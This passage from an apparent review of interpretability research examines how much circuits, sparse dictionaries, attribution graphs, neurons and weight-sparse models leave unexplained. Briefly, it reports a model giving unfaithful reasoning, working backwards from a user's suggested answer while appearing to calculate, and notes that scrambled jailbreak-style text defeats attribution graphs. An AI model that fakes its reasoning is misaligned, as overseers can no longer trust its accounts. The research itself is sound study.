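Chen and colleagues also found a circuit with only three connections that gets 86.7% of the answers right. It runs from the input through the first MLP layer to head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, and then to the output. This is odd because head 10.7 suppresses the correct name in the intact model. With its other inputs set to zero, the head probably attends equally to every earlier token and suppresses each one. John appears twice and Mary once, so John would be suppressed more and Mary would have the higher score. If so,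 the circuit gets the right answer by a method the intact model does not use.

How much circuits can differ depends on what they have to reproduce. Chen and colleagues used one method to search for circuits under two different requirements. The least similar pair shared 6.4% of their connections when circuits only had to choose the right name, and 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token. Much of the disagreement between circuits may therefore come from testing them on a single choice between two names, which many different parts of the model can get right.

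## How much sparse dictionaries and attribution graphs leave out

A circuit explanation covers one task, whereas a sparse dictionary has to account for everything that passes through one site in a network, on any text. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained three SAEs on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Each left at most 35% of the variance of the activations unexplained. The largest had 34 million latents, but Gao and colleagues note that only 12 million of them still activated.

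Some later dictionaries have smaller errors, though on different targets. Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders, which approximate the outputs of MLP layers. Their largest one for a small 18-layer model had 10 million latents and an average error of 11.5%. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger model, had an error of 21.7%, despite having 30 million latents and using more of them per token.

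An average over layers can also hide where the unexplained variance is. When Zhuo and colleagues gave a transcoder ten active latents at every layer of Qwen3-8B, it left 5–12% of the variance unexplained in the first few layers and over 40% in layers 15 to 19. Letting the transcoder move latents from the last layers to the middle ones lowered the error in the middle layers by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. Lindsey and colleagues usually found the more abstract concepts in the middle of Claude 3.5 Haiku's attribution graphs. If the same is true of Qwen3-8B, the transcoder leaves the most variance unexplained in the layers where an explanation would be most interesting.

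### Scoring an explanation by training compute

To measure the effect on behavior, Gao and colleagues fed the reconstructions of a 16-million-latent SAE into the rest of GPT-4. They expressed the resulting loss as an amount of training compute. This works because a language model's loss falls fairly predictably as its developers spend more compute on training it. Let $L(C)$ be the loss of a model trained with compute $C$. The score is

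$$\frac{C'}{C_{\text{full}}}, \qquad \text{where } L(C') = L_{\text{explanation}} .$$

With the reconstruction inserted, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as an intact model trained with 10% of its compute would.

The 90% sounds worse than it is, because each additional unit of compute improves the model less than the one before. As a hypothetical example, suppose a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss from 2.2 to 2.0. Cutting compute by 90% then adds 0.2 to the loss, and the model still gives the correct token about 82% of its original probability, on geometric average. Cutting it by half would add only about 0.06.

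Researchers can calculate the compute score without choosing an ablation. Its main drawback is that it requires a curve of loss against compute for comparable models, which outsiders rarely have for a commercial system. Equal loss also doesn't mean equal abilities, since a damaged GPT-4 and a smaller intact model could fail on different text. The 10% figure applies only to one site, five sixths of the way through the network, and to passages of 64 tokens.

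For open models, researchers can report the added loss. Delisle and Tan (2026) did this in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* for small SAEs at the middle layer of nine models. The reconstructions added between 0.08 and 0.24 to the loss, so the correct token kept between 92% and 79% of its original probability.

Replacing several layers at once is a harder test. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) replaced four layers of the language model Pythia-1.4B, using either ordinary SAEs or a new type, ReSAEs, which learn only the part of a layer's activation that a linear map from the previous chosen layer can't predict. ReSAEs explained less of the variance than ordinary SAEs at every sparsity level (78–86% against 82–90%), but they preserved the model's predictions better when every dictionary received activations from the undamaged model. With 320 active latents per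 layer, the loss rose from 2.260 to 2.398.

When later dictionaries received activations already changed by earlier replacements, ReSAEs did better only with 160 or more active latents. The comparison also favors them somewhat, because a ReSAE reconstruction of a late layer also uses latents from the earlier dictionaries. Even so, this is a clear case of dictionaries that explained less of the variance but preserved more of the model's behavior.

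### How a few large activations inflate the variance score

In many language models, a few tokens, often including the first token of the text, have enormous activations in a handful of dimensions. These massive activations depend little on what the text says. They are connected to attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their content.

Variance is an average of squares, so rare but huge values can dominate it. Suppose 98 out of 100 activations have length 1 and point in many directions, while the other two have length 100 and point the same way. The direction of those two accounts for about 99.5% of the variance. Delisle and Tan found that, in the middle layers of ten models, the direction of greatest variance (the first principal component) accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the total. An SAE can therefore get an excellent score by reconstructing one direction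 well, even if it does poorly on everything else.

The size of the distortion follows from the definition of FVU. Split the reconstruction error into a part along the dominant direction, $e_{\parallel}$, and a part at right angles to it, $e_{\perp}$. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared lengths of the two parts add up to the squared length of the whole error. If $V$ is the total variance and $w$ is the dominant direction's share of it, then $wV$ lies along that direction and $(1-w)V$ lies outside it. So

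$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert e_{\parallel}\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert e_{\perp}\rVert^2}{V} = w\,\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert e_{\parallel}\rVert^2}{wV} + (1-w)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert e_{\perp}\rVert^2}{(1-w)V} .$$

The first fraction on the right is the FVU along the dominant direction, and the second is the FVU outside it. SAEs rebuild the dominant direction almost perfectly. In Delisle and Tan's experiments, less than 0.3% of the total error lay along it. Dropping that term gives

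$$\text{FVU}_{\text{outside}} \approx \frac{\text{FVU}}{1-w} .$$

For Qwen-2.5-7B, $w$ was 99.888%, so $1/(1-w)$ is about 890. The SAEs explained 99.96% of the variance, leaving 0.037% unexplained. Multiplying that remainder by 890 gives an estimated error of about 33% outside the dominant direction, and the measured error was 33.0%. Across the models checked, the approximation was accurate to within 0.2%.

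A dictionary that perfectly rebuilt only the dominant direction would already have explained 99.89%. Everything the Qwen SAEs captured about the other 3,583 dimensions raised the score by only 0.07 percentage points.

| Model | Share of variance in the dominant direction | Unexplained, all directions | Unexplained outside it | Unexplained outside it, after training without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
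| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.89% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 21.8% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 13.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 24.3% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.3% | 28.4% | 27.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 21.5% |

By the usual score, the SAEs' error on Gemma-2-9B is 180 times that on Qwen-2.5-7B, but the Qwen SAEs are less accurate outside the dominant direction.

These dictionaries were small, with four times as many latents as the activation has dimensions and 64 latents active per token. They were trained on five million tokens of Wikipedia text, also a small amount, so the best available SAEs would probably leave smaller residues than those in the table.

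How much published scores are inflated depends on how the researchers prepared the activations. In three collections of SAEs (Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's dictionaries for GPT-2), the error outside the dominant direction is only 1.02 to 1.05 times the total error. OpenAI's researchers rescaled all activations to the same length before encoding them, which stops the largest ones from dominating. If the same GPT-2 dictionary is scored on the original activations, the ratio is 10.9.

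For Gemma Scope 2, the median ratio is 2.1. For Qwen Scope it is 98.8, but the developers had left extreme activations out of training. Once Delisle and Tan excluded about 0.8% of activations from the scoring as well, the ratio fell to about 1.03. Zhuo and colleagues discarded extreme tokens in both training and evaluation, so their figure of 27% is probably not badly inflated. Leaving out only the first token of each text isn't always enough. In Llama-3.1-8B it cuts the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stays at 99.7%.

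### Training without the dominant direction

As a remedy, Delisle and Tan subtract the dominant direction from each activation, train the SAE on what remains, and add the removed component back to the reconstruction. The language model still receives this component, which its attention sinks depend on, but the SAE no longer needs latents to represent it.

In Qwen-2.5-7B, this reduced the error outside the dominant direction by 33.9% and the added loss by 43.8%, from 0.115 to 0.065. In the other models, the error fell by only 0.8% to 4.9% and the added loss by only 0.6% to 10.6%.

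The difference seems to come from how many latents the SAEs were using for the dominant direction. On tokens with massive activations, ordinary SAEs for three of the models used about 63 of their 64 active latents for directions that partly lined up with it. On all other tokens, the SAEs for GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B used no more than three latents this way, but those for Qwen-2.5-7B still used about 27. Removing the dominant direction therefore freed many more latents in the Qwen SAEs.

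The 33.9% improvement comes partly from unusual tokens. Fewer than 2% of the tokens account for two thirds of it, and on the rest the squared error fell by about 15%. The correction fixes a misleading score and, in one model, noticeably improves the dictionary, but most of the error remains.

The same confound affects the part of the activations that SAEs do appear to explain. An SAE could rebuild the dominant direction with one latent that points along it, or with several that point partly along it and whose sideways components cancel, just as equal steps northeast and northwest add up to a move north. When an SAE keeps a fixed number of latents per token, training doesn't favor the single latent, so each run can settle on a different combination. Removing one latent from such a combination breaks the cancellation and leaves a large sideways error, which makes the latent look very important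 even though it may correspond to nothing in the network.

In the five most affected models, an average of about 47 of the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage had no close match in a second training run. Among 50 latents picked at random, an average of 19 to 27 had no match, depending on the model. After Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction, 73% to 99.5% of the 50 most damaging latents recurred in the models with this problem. An SAE can thus achieve a low FVU partly by reconstructing variance without identifying a feature.

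### Why the two graph scores move so differently

An attribution graph combines many reconstructions, so moderate errors at each layer can add up. The most direct test is to replace every MLP layer with the transcoder's output and leave the errors uncorrected. When Ameisen and colleagues did this with their largest transcoder for an 18-layer model, the resulting model's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of prompts. They had excluded prompts on which the original model was wrong or at least 80% confident.

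The graph scores penalize a transcoder's errors less, because error nodes restore whatever it missed. Ameisen and colleagues compared cross-layer transcoders with per-layer ones, which are trained separately and write only to their own layer. Each set had 10 million latents. In a pair of graphs presented as representative, the replacement score was 0.61 for the cross-layer version and 0.37 for the per-layer version, while the completeness scores were almost the same, at 0.80 and 0.78.

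As in the invented chain of latents earlier, every additional step on a path lowers the replacement score but not completeness. In another pair of graphs, the average path from prompt to output was 2.3 steps long with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer ones. Treating completeness as the chance that one step is free of error gives a rough prediction of the replacement scores:

$$0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60, \qquad 0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40 .$$

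These calculated values are close to the reported 0.61 and 0.37, even though the path lengths come from a different prompt. If the per-layer graph had also averaged 2.3 steps, the same calculation would give it a score of about 0.56. Shorter paths therefore seem to account for most of the gap between the two replacement scores, and better explanations of each step for only a small part.

Shorter paths can hide how features interact. Given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contains a seven-step path made up entirely of features for Copenhagen. The cross-layer graph collapses these steps into features at the first layer. The shorter path is easier to read and has fewer places where a missing feature could break it. But the per-layer graph also shows features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph can't show. If these features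 also reinforce each other in the original model, the cross-layer graph is the less faithful of the two, despite its better score.

### Graph scores for newer dictionaries

Zhuo and colleagues scored four cross-layer transcoders on the same 100 prompts. The transcoders differ in how they choose which latents to activate:

| Transcoder | Active latents per token | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
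| Ameisen and colleagues, cross-layer | 88 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Ameisen and colleagues, per-layer | not given | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Zhuo and colleagues, a learned threshold for each latent | 452 | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Zhuo and colleagues, ten latents at every layer | 360 | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Zhuo and colleagues, one budget for a whole batch of tokens | 289 | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Zhuo and colleagues, one budget per token, shared across layers | 360 | 0.617 | 0.902 |

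The best replacement score from 2026 is almost the same as the best from 2025, while completeness is ten points higher. Comparing these scores doesn't measure progress, because the models and dictionaries differ. The 2026 model, Qwen3-8B, has 36 layers, twice as many as Anthropic's small model, and longer paths would lower the replacement score even if each step were better explained. The newer dictionaries are also much smaller, with about 1.2 million latents in total.

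The choice of prompts also affects the results. Zhuo and colleagues kept only prompts whose next token had not already appeared in the text, which excludes simple copying, as in the Aunt Sally example. These graphs explain such copying poorly.

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, scored attribution graphs of whole conversations. Their graphs have one node per feature for each turn, whereas ordinary graphs have one for each token. They compared three SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct: one trained on single tokens, one trained on the average activation over a turn, and a nested SAE that learns both. The nested SAE had the highest replacement and completeness scores, but its normalized error in reconstructing single tokens was slightly higher than that of the single-token SAE (0.167 against 0.162).

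Both scores also rose as conversations got longer. Der and colleagues suggest that longer conversations may spread the computation over more features, but they did not test this. Until someone does, comparing graph scores for prompts of different lengths is risky.

### What the graph scores do not count

The published scores describe full graphs, which are too large to read. Researchers instead study pruned graphs, which leave out more than those scores indicate. Ameisen and colleagues prune graphs by removing the nodes and connections with the least influence on the output. For one prompt about an acronym, a lightly pruned graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87. Their default setting reduced the graph to 55 nodes and the score to 0.70, and a graph with 27 nodes scored 0.58.

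A graph can also be wrong about the part it covers. Ameisen and colleagues changed activations in the original model and checked whether the effects matched those in the replacement model that the graph describes. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity was about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match), but the normalized squared error was already about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Error nodes make the graph's output exact on the original prompt, so neither graph score reveals this problem.

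Ameisen and colleagues first discuss the omission of attention patterns. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The attribution graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that marks the text after "(B)" as the correct option. It doesn't show how the model recognized 1945 as correct, because that step works through attention. The researchers found three "correct answer" features that play a crucial role by running further experiments, but their account of how these features direct attention is partly conjecture.

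Lindsey and colleagues found the same gap when they studied a case of unfaithful reasoning. A user suggested an answer to a math problem, and the model worked backwards from it while appearing to calculate. Their attribution graph shows the backward reasoning but not why the model attended to the user's suggestion.

Graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question. These are on by default, and features for familiar people and facts switch them off. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher needs to know what suppressed the "can't answer" features, but the graph omits those features by default. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin. Because there are tens of millions of inactive features, this works only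 if someone already has an idea of what to look for.

Error nodes, which the scores do count, can dominate a graph. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malware with its spelling scrambled, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had led the model to refuse. The text was very unlike the transcoder's training data. This is worrying for safety work because people trying to get around a model's safeguards often write unusual text.

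The labels that people give features also leave out some of what the features do. Ameisen and colleagues consider this a major source of error, because their labels are usually much too coarse to predict exactly when a feature is active. For addition, they could check their labels by running the model on every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, and they found that they had mislabeled several features. One feature had seemed to respond to any sum ending in 5, but it actually responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. No such complete check exists for features about refusals or emotions.

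Larger dictionaries may make labeling harder. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became more specific as the dictionary grew. A larger dictionary leaves less error, but it can split one idea into many features that a person then has to put back together.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they gained satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts, a figure that reflects all of these gaps. A missing feature can also be ambiguous. In their study of rhyming poetry, they found features for a planned rhyme word in about half of the poems. In the other half, either the transcoder had failed to capture the plan or the model had not made one, and they could not tell which from the graphs.

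## The view that better methods will explain most of what is left

According to the first of the three views, gaps like the missing rhyme plans usually result from limitations of the method, and better methods will fill most of them.

The most confident supporters of this view want to understand networks completely, a goal they call ambitious interpretability. They admit that nobody has a fully precise definition of complete understanding, but researchers can already compare explanations, preferring those that are smaller and pass stricter tests. Every current method scores zero on the strictest tests anyone can devise, so progress means passing harder tests than before.

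Their main evidence is that circuits have shrunk. Wang and colleagues' 2022 circuit for the John-and-Mary task has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels, and doesn't explain the MLP layers. By late 2025, researchers could explain behaviors they considered about as complex with half a dozen channels and neurons. The newer circuits also passed a harder test. Wang and colleagues replaced the heads outside their circuit with averages over similar prompts, which still carry the information that a name comes next. The newer circuits had to work with averages over the model's whole training text.

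Supporters acknowledge a weakness in the comparison. GPT-2 was an ordinary model, whereas the newer circuits come from models that researchers trained to have simple circuits.

### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) changed the network itself instead of training a dictionary to untangle it. Leo Gao, of OpenAI, also led the earlier study of dictionaries for GPT-4. Weights are the numbers a network learns in training, and each nonzero weight connects two of its parts. Almost all the weights are nonzero in an ordinary, dense transformer and zero in a weight-sparse one.

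After every training step, the researchers kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They began with a dense network and gradually kept fewer weights, until about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. They also set three quarters of the activations at each site to zero. Each neuron in such a network can read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream, so the network can't easily spread one concept over many neurons.

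The models learned to predict Python code. The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 86% for the right answer. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models that predicted code equally well.

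The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening quotation mark. One detects a quotation mark of either kind, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string. The circuit still works when the rest of the model outputs only averages, and the model fails at the task without the circuit.

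Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text, and a later head uses the average to decide. If this is right, the model should fail on long lists, because the extra items dilute the average and make a nested list look flat. Gao and colleagues found this failure in both the sparse model and dense models of similar ability. They could also make the sparse model add an unwanted bracket by putting an unmatched one in a comment. The failure on long lists is stronger evidence of the practical kind Shlegeris asked for than the extra sentence in the John-and-Mary task, because few people would have predicted it without knowing the mechanism.

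Even here, some of the model's activity remains unexplained. The string circuit uses nine of the 41 connections between its main components and the rest of the network, and the explanation doesn't cover what the other 32 do on other text. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections in total, and the researchers thought it would be hard to trace that circuit without already knowing the task. They interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day.

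### From sparse models to the models in use

Weight-sparse models are easier to interpret, but the computing power they need may limit their use. They take 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of the same ability, for both training and use. Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models will never match the efficiency of dense ones, and scaling them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable is still difficult. At a fixed size, making a model sparser makes it easier to interpret but less capable. Making it wider with the same number of nonzero weights improves both interpretability and capability.

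The researchers suggest that sparse models could reveal patterns that also occur in dense ones. As a first test, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, and trained "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. They gave the models a string that opened with a double quotation mark, set the sparse model's quote-type channel to the value it takes for a single mark, and translated that change into the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Both experiments used hand-picked channels in four-layer models, so they are only a small step towards explaining the models people use.

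OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the sparse models also remain unexplained. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) estimated how large these parts are by testing nonzero weights one at a time. They set a weight to zero, found the places in the text where this changed the model's predictions most, and had a language model write a short rule for recognizing such places. If the rule is good, restoring the weight only where the rule applies should undo most of the increase in loss. They scored each rule by how much loss this recovered, compared with removing the weight everywhere.

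A rule that applies almost everywhere would score well while explaining nothing. The researchers therefore also tested restoring the weight only where the rule did not apply. A weight passed if restoring it where its rule applied repaired at least 75% of the damage, restoring it elsewhere repaired at most 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text.

| Model | Weights that pass on the original text | On new text | Reliably, over ten new texts |
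|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense language model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, but 85% of the nonzero weights sampled from OpenAI's model have no reliable rule for when they matter. This figure doesn't measure how much of the model's behavior is unexplained, because many weights hardly affect the loss. Among the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models, about a quarter have such a rule. Some of the others may make sense only as part of a group, which this test can't detect. Even a reliable rule is only a partial explanation, because it leaves out what the weight contributes.

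### The case for reading neurons directly

Others think ordinary networks are much more readable than most researchers have assumed. Researchers turned to dictionaries because many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In the image model Inception v1, one neuron responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a small language model described in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and the leading explanation for them was superposition.

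Nick Cammarata, now at the AI startup Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread this evidence. He had helped find the circuit used to introduce the idea of superposition. In that circuit, Inception v1 seemed to spread a car feature over unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. He now reports that nothing in the network reads that combination of neurons.

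He also retrained Inception v1 with later improvements in network design, keeping its size and training data the same. In the original, almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret, but in the new version 99–100% were. He then varied the network's size by a factor of 300. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader concepts, with one neuron for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds. If networks with too few neurons pack unrelated concepts together, these versions should have been the messiest.

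For language models, his evidence is more preliminary. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two half-neurons, because they often have different roles. In Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of half-neurons have one main role, about 7% have two related roles, and 2–4% remain mysterious. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

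The two projects used different standards, so the jump from 1.7% to 90% does not measure progress. The percentages depend heavily on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic, but someone who had watched it develop would see one concept that had grown. Cammarata calls this pattern recursive generalization and thinks it explains most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity. He also says that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and are only a rough guide.

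The essay drew attention in October 2026. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in *MIT Technology Review*, one researcher called it a major moment in scientific history. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Cammarata agreed that some people had taken his claims too far and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

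Hilton's figure of 0.01% and Cammarata's figure of 90% may conflict less than they seem to, because a person could label every neuron in a network correctly and still not know how the neurons together produce a proof or a lie.

### What a label on a neuron covers

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP neurons for each token. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations of the neurons in use, the loss rose by only 2.9%. If the original loss had been 2.0, the model would still give the correct token about 94% of its original probability. Most of what neurons contribute therefore comes from a minority of strong activations, which are the easiest to describe.

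The researchers then had AI agents investigate individual neurons and write descriptions of them. Using only a description, another model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. In the hardest test, it predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. Substituting these predictions for the real activations repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, on a scale where 100% was the most any such substitution could repair.

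A residue of 27% is small for a description in plain language, but it applies to one neuron at a time. To explain a whole prediction this way, researchers would have to replace many neurons at once. In the induction-head experiments, three partial explanations scored between 51% and 90% separately but 35% when combined. Tigges and colleagues also describe some neurons as genuinely polysemantic, meaning that they have more than one meaning. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that it is unclear how far the results extend to commercial models, because the designs of those models are not public.

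A label based on what activates a neuron may miss what the neuron does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that makes the word "John" more likely, both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. The neuron is hard to understand from its input, but its effect on the output is simple.

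Shone and Dunlap looked at outputs and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. This weakens the argument that information spread over many neurons must be unreadable.

Neuron labels also have practical uses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons that seemed relevant to harmful text and used them as detectors without further training. These detectors generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods, and neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors. However, an explanation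 can be good enough for these tasks and still leave much of the network's computation unexplained.

### Transcoder latents that copy neurons

If neurons are good units, dictionaries may have been relearning them. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) searched 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models for latents whose input and output directions both closely match those of a single neuron. In the late layers of the Gemma models, the share of latents that matched a neuron rose from 6% in the smallest model to 37% in the largest. Because these latents are active much more often than others, they accounted for 58% to 83% of all activations. Early layers had few matches.

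When researchers trained a transcoder with a million latents twice, from different random starting points, only about 22,000 latents recurred, close to the number of half-neurons (20,480) in the layer the transcoder imitates. The remaining latents often seemed arbitrary, and in one common type of transcoder, many of them had stayed close to the random directions they started with.

A further test compared how the transcoder and the original layer respond to tiny changes in their input. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the full transcoder scored about 0.3. The latents that match neurons scored about the same on their own, while all the other latents together scored only about 0.05.

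Shabalin and Piotrowski also replaced the MLP layer with just its most active neurons, followed by a simple learned correction. This replacement left much more variance unexplained than transcoders did, but it reproduced the original model's predictions better. At least some of the variance that transcoders explain therefore appears irrelevant to what the model does, and efforts to improve their variance scores may be partly misdirected.

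But transcoder latents are sometimes a better choice than neurons. When the researchers looked for units that respond to particular two-word phrases, the transcoder's best candidate did respond to the phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with close to zero for neurons. Gemma 3 4B represented "red" with three polysemantic neurons, and the transcoder combined neurons into a clean "red" latent. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as latents when the researchers looked only at the strongest activations, but noticeably harder when they included weaker ones. The study covered only ordinary dense models with up to 27 billion parameters.

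### Curved features

A neuron or a dictionary latent adds a multiple of one fixed direction, but networks represent some properties with curved shapes, which mathematicians call manifolds. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B represents properties that vary continuously. They found the days of the week arranged in a cycle and colors arranged on a curved surface, with hue running around it. Moving an activation gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" also changed the model's predictions gradually, so the shape affects what the model does.

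To describe such cases, they replace the fixed directions in the linear representation hypothesis with curves and surfaces:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(m_i) .$$

Here $S$ is the small set of concepts present, $m_i$ is a position on the $i$-th curve or surface, and $f_i$ gives the corresponding point in activation space. If every curve is a straight ray from the origin, this reduces to the old hypothesis.

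An SAE can represent a curved feature well or badly. In the good case, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture, the same small group of latents covers the whole shape. For example, if hue forms a circle of radius 1 in a plane, four latents pointing north, south, east and west can reconstruct every point on it exactly, with at most two active at a time.

An SAE can also place many latents around the circle, each responsible for a short stretch. They call this tiling. If only one latent is active at a time, a point at an angle $\delta$ from the nearest latent leaves a squared error of at least $\sin^2\delta$. Averaging over the circle gives, for $N$ evenly spaced latents,

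$$\text{FVU} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\sin(2\pi/N)}{2\pi/N}\right) .$$

The FVU is 5.0% with 8 latents, 1.3% with 16, and 0.3% with 32. Larger dictionaries therefore score better, but none of them identifies the circle. A researcher would see a list of narrow color features and might conclude that the model contains many rare details, when it contains one simple shape.

Bhalla and colleagues tested this on artificial data made from known shapes, using an SAE with 512 latents. Capture worked best with about four latents active at a time. With fewer, the SAE split the shapes among unrelated groups of latents, and with more, it used many redundant latents with overlapping roles, a problem they call dilution. In real language models, SAEs mostly showed a fragmented mixture of capture and tiling.

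This could explain some familiar problems. Two training runs can divide up the same circle in different places, so their latents won't match even though both sets describe it accurately. Steering with one latent pushes an activation off the curve instead of along it. As a partial remedy, the researchers looked for groups of latents that tend to be active together or are rarely active together. On the artificial data, this method recovered the original shapes without prior information about them. It is less reliable in real models because some latents belong to several shapes.

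### Doubts about features as such

More fundamentally, a complete list of features, straight or curved, might not explain a network at all. There is good evidence that networks represent many properties as directions, but this does not show that everything a network does consists of operations on features that each have a simple meaning.

One problem is deciding what counts as a simple feature. "Dog" and "greyhound" both seem simple, but it is unclear whether a network should have a separate feature for each or build "greyhound" from "dog". A dictionary with enough latents will also start to give combinations of features their own latents. If a network represents four sizes and five materials separately, nine features describe them, but a large dictionary could have a latent for each of the 20 pairs. That dictionary would look more detailed but hide the fact that the network represents size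 and material separately.

Some parts of a computation may also have no meaning in terms of the text. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and nobody could interpret the counter by looking only at the program's input and output. A network can also follow a rule of grammar without having a feature for the rule, just as most speakers follow rules they couldn't state. In that case the knowledge is in how the parts work together, so a search for features would not find it.

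### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition looks for such knowledge in the weights, which do the computing, instead of in activations. Its developers split each weight matrix $W$ into a sum of simpler matrices,

$$W = P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_C ,$$

and train these components so that only a few matter for any one input. Ideally, each component is one mechanism, such as recalling a particular kind of fact. The first such method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, appeared in January 2025. Goodfire published *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, by Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues, in June of that year.

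The results for single weights suggest why this might be necessary. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found a reliable rule for only 0.4% of the weights in Pythia-70m, so individual weights are poor units for a dense model even if its neurons are good ones. A neuron combines many weights, and it may be easy to say what activates it but hard to say how those weights produce the activation. Parameter decomposition is meant to explain how they do. As Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also point out, its main risk is that the components may reflect how the decomposition was trained instead of what the model computes. Dictionaries carry the same risk.

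If the components add up exactly to the original weights, the method leaves no reconstruction error. It still doesn't explain any components that nobody can describe, or whatever the model loses when researchers switch off the components that an input supposedly doesn't need.

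## The view that what is left is a long tail of real details

The second view of the residue is that a language model has learned too many rare, specific things to list, so even a method that described every component perfectly could leave most of the model undescribed.

### Olah's dark matter

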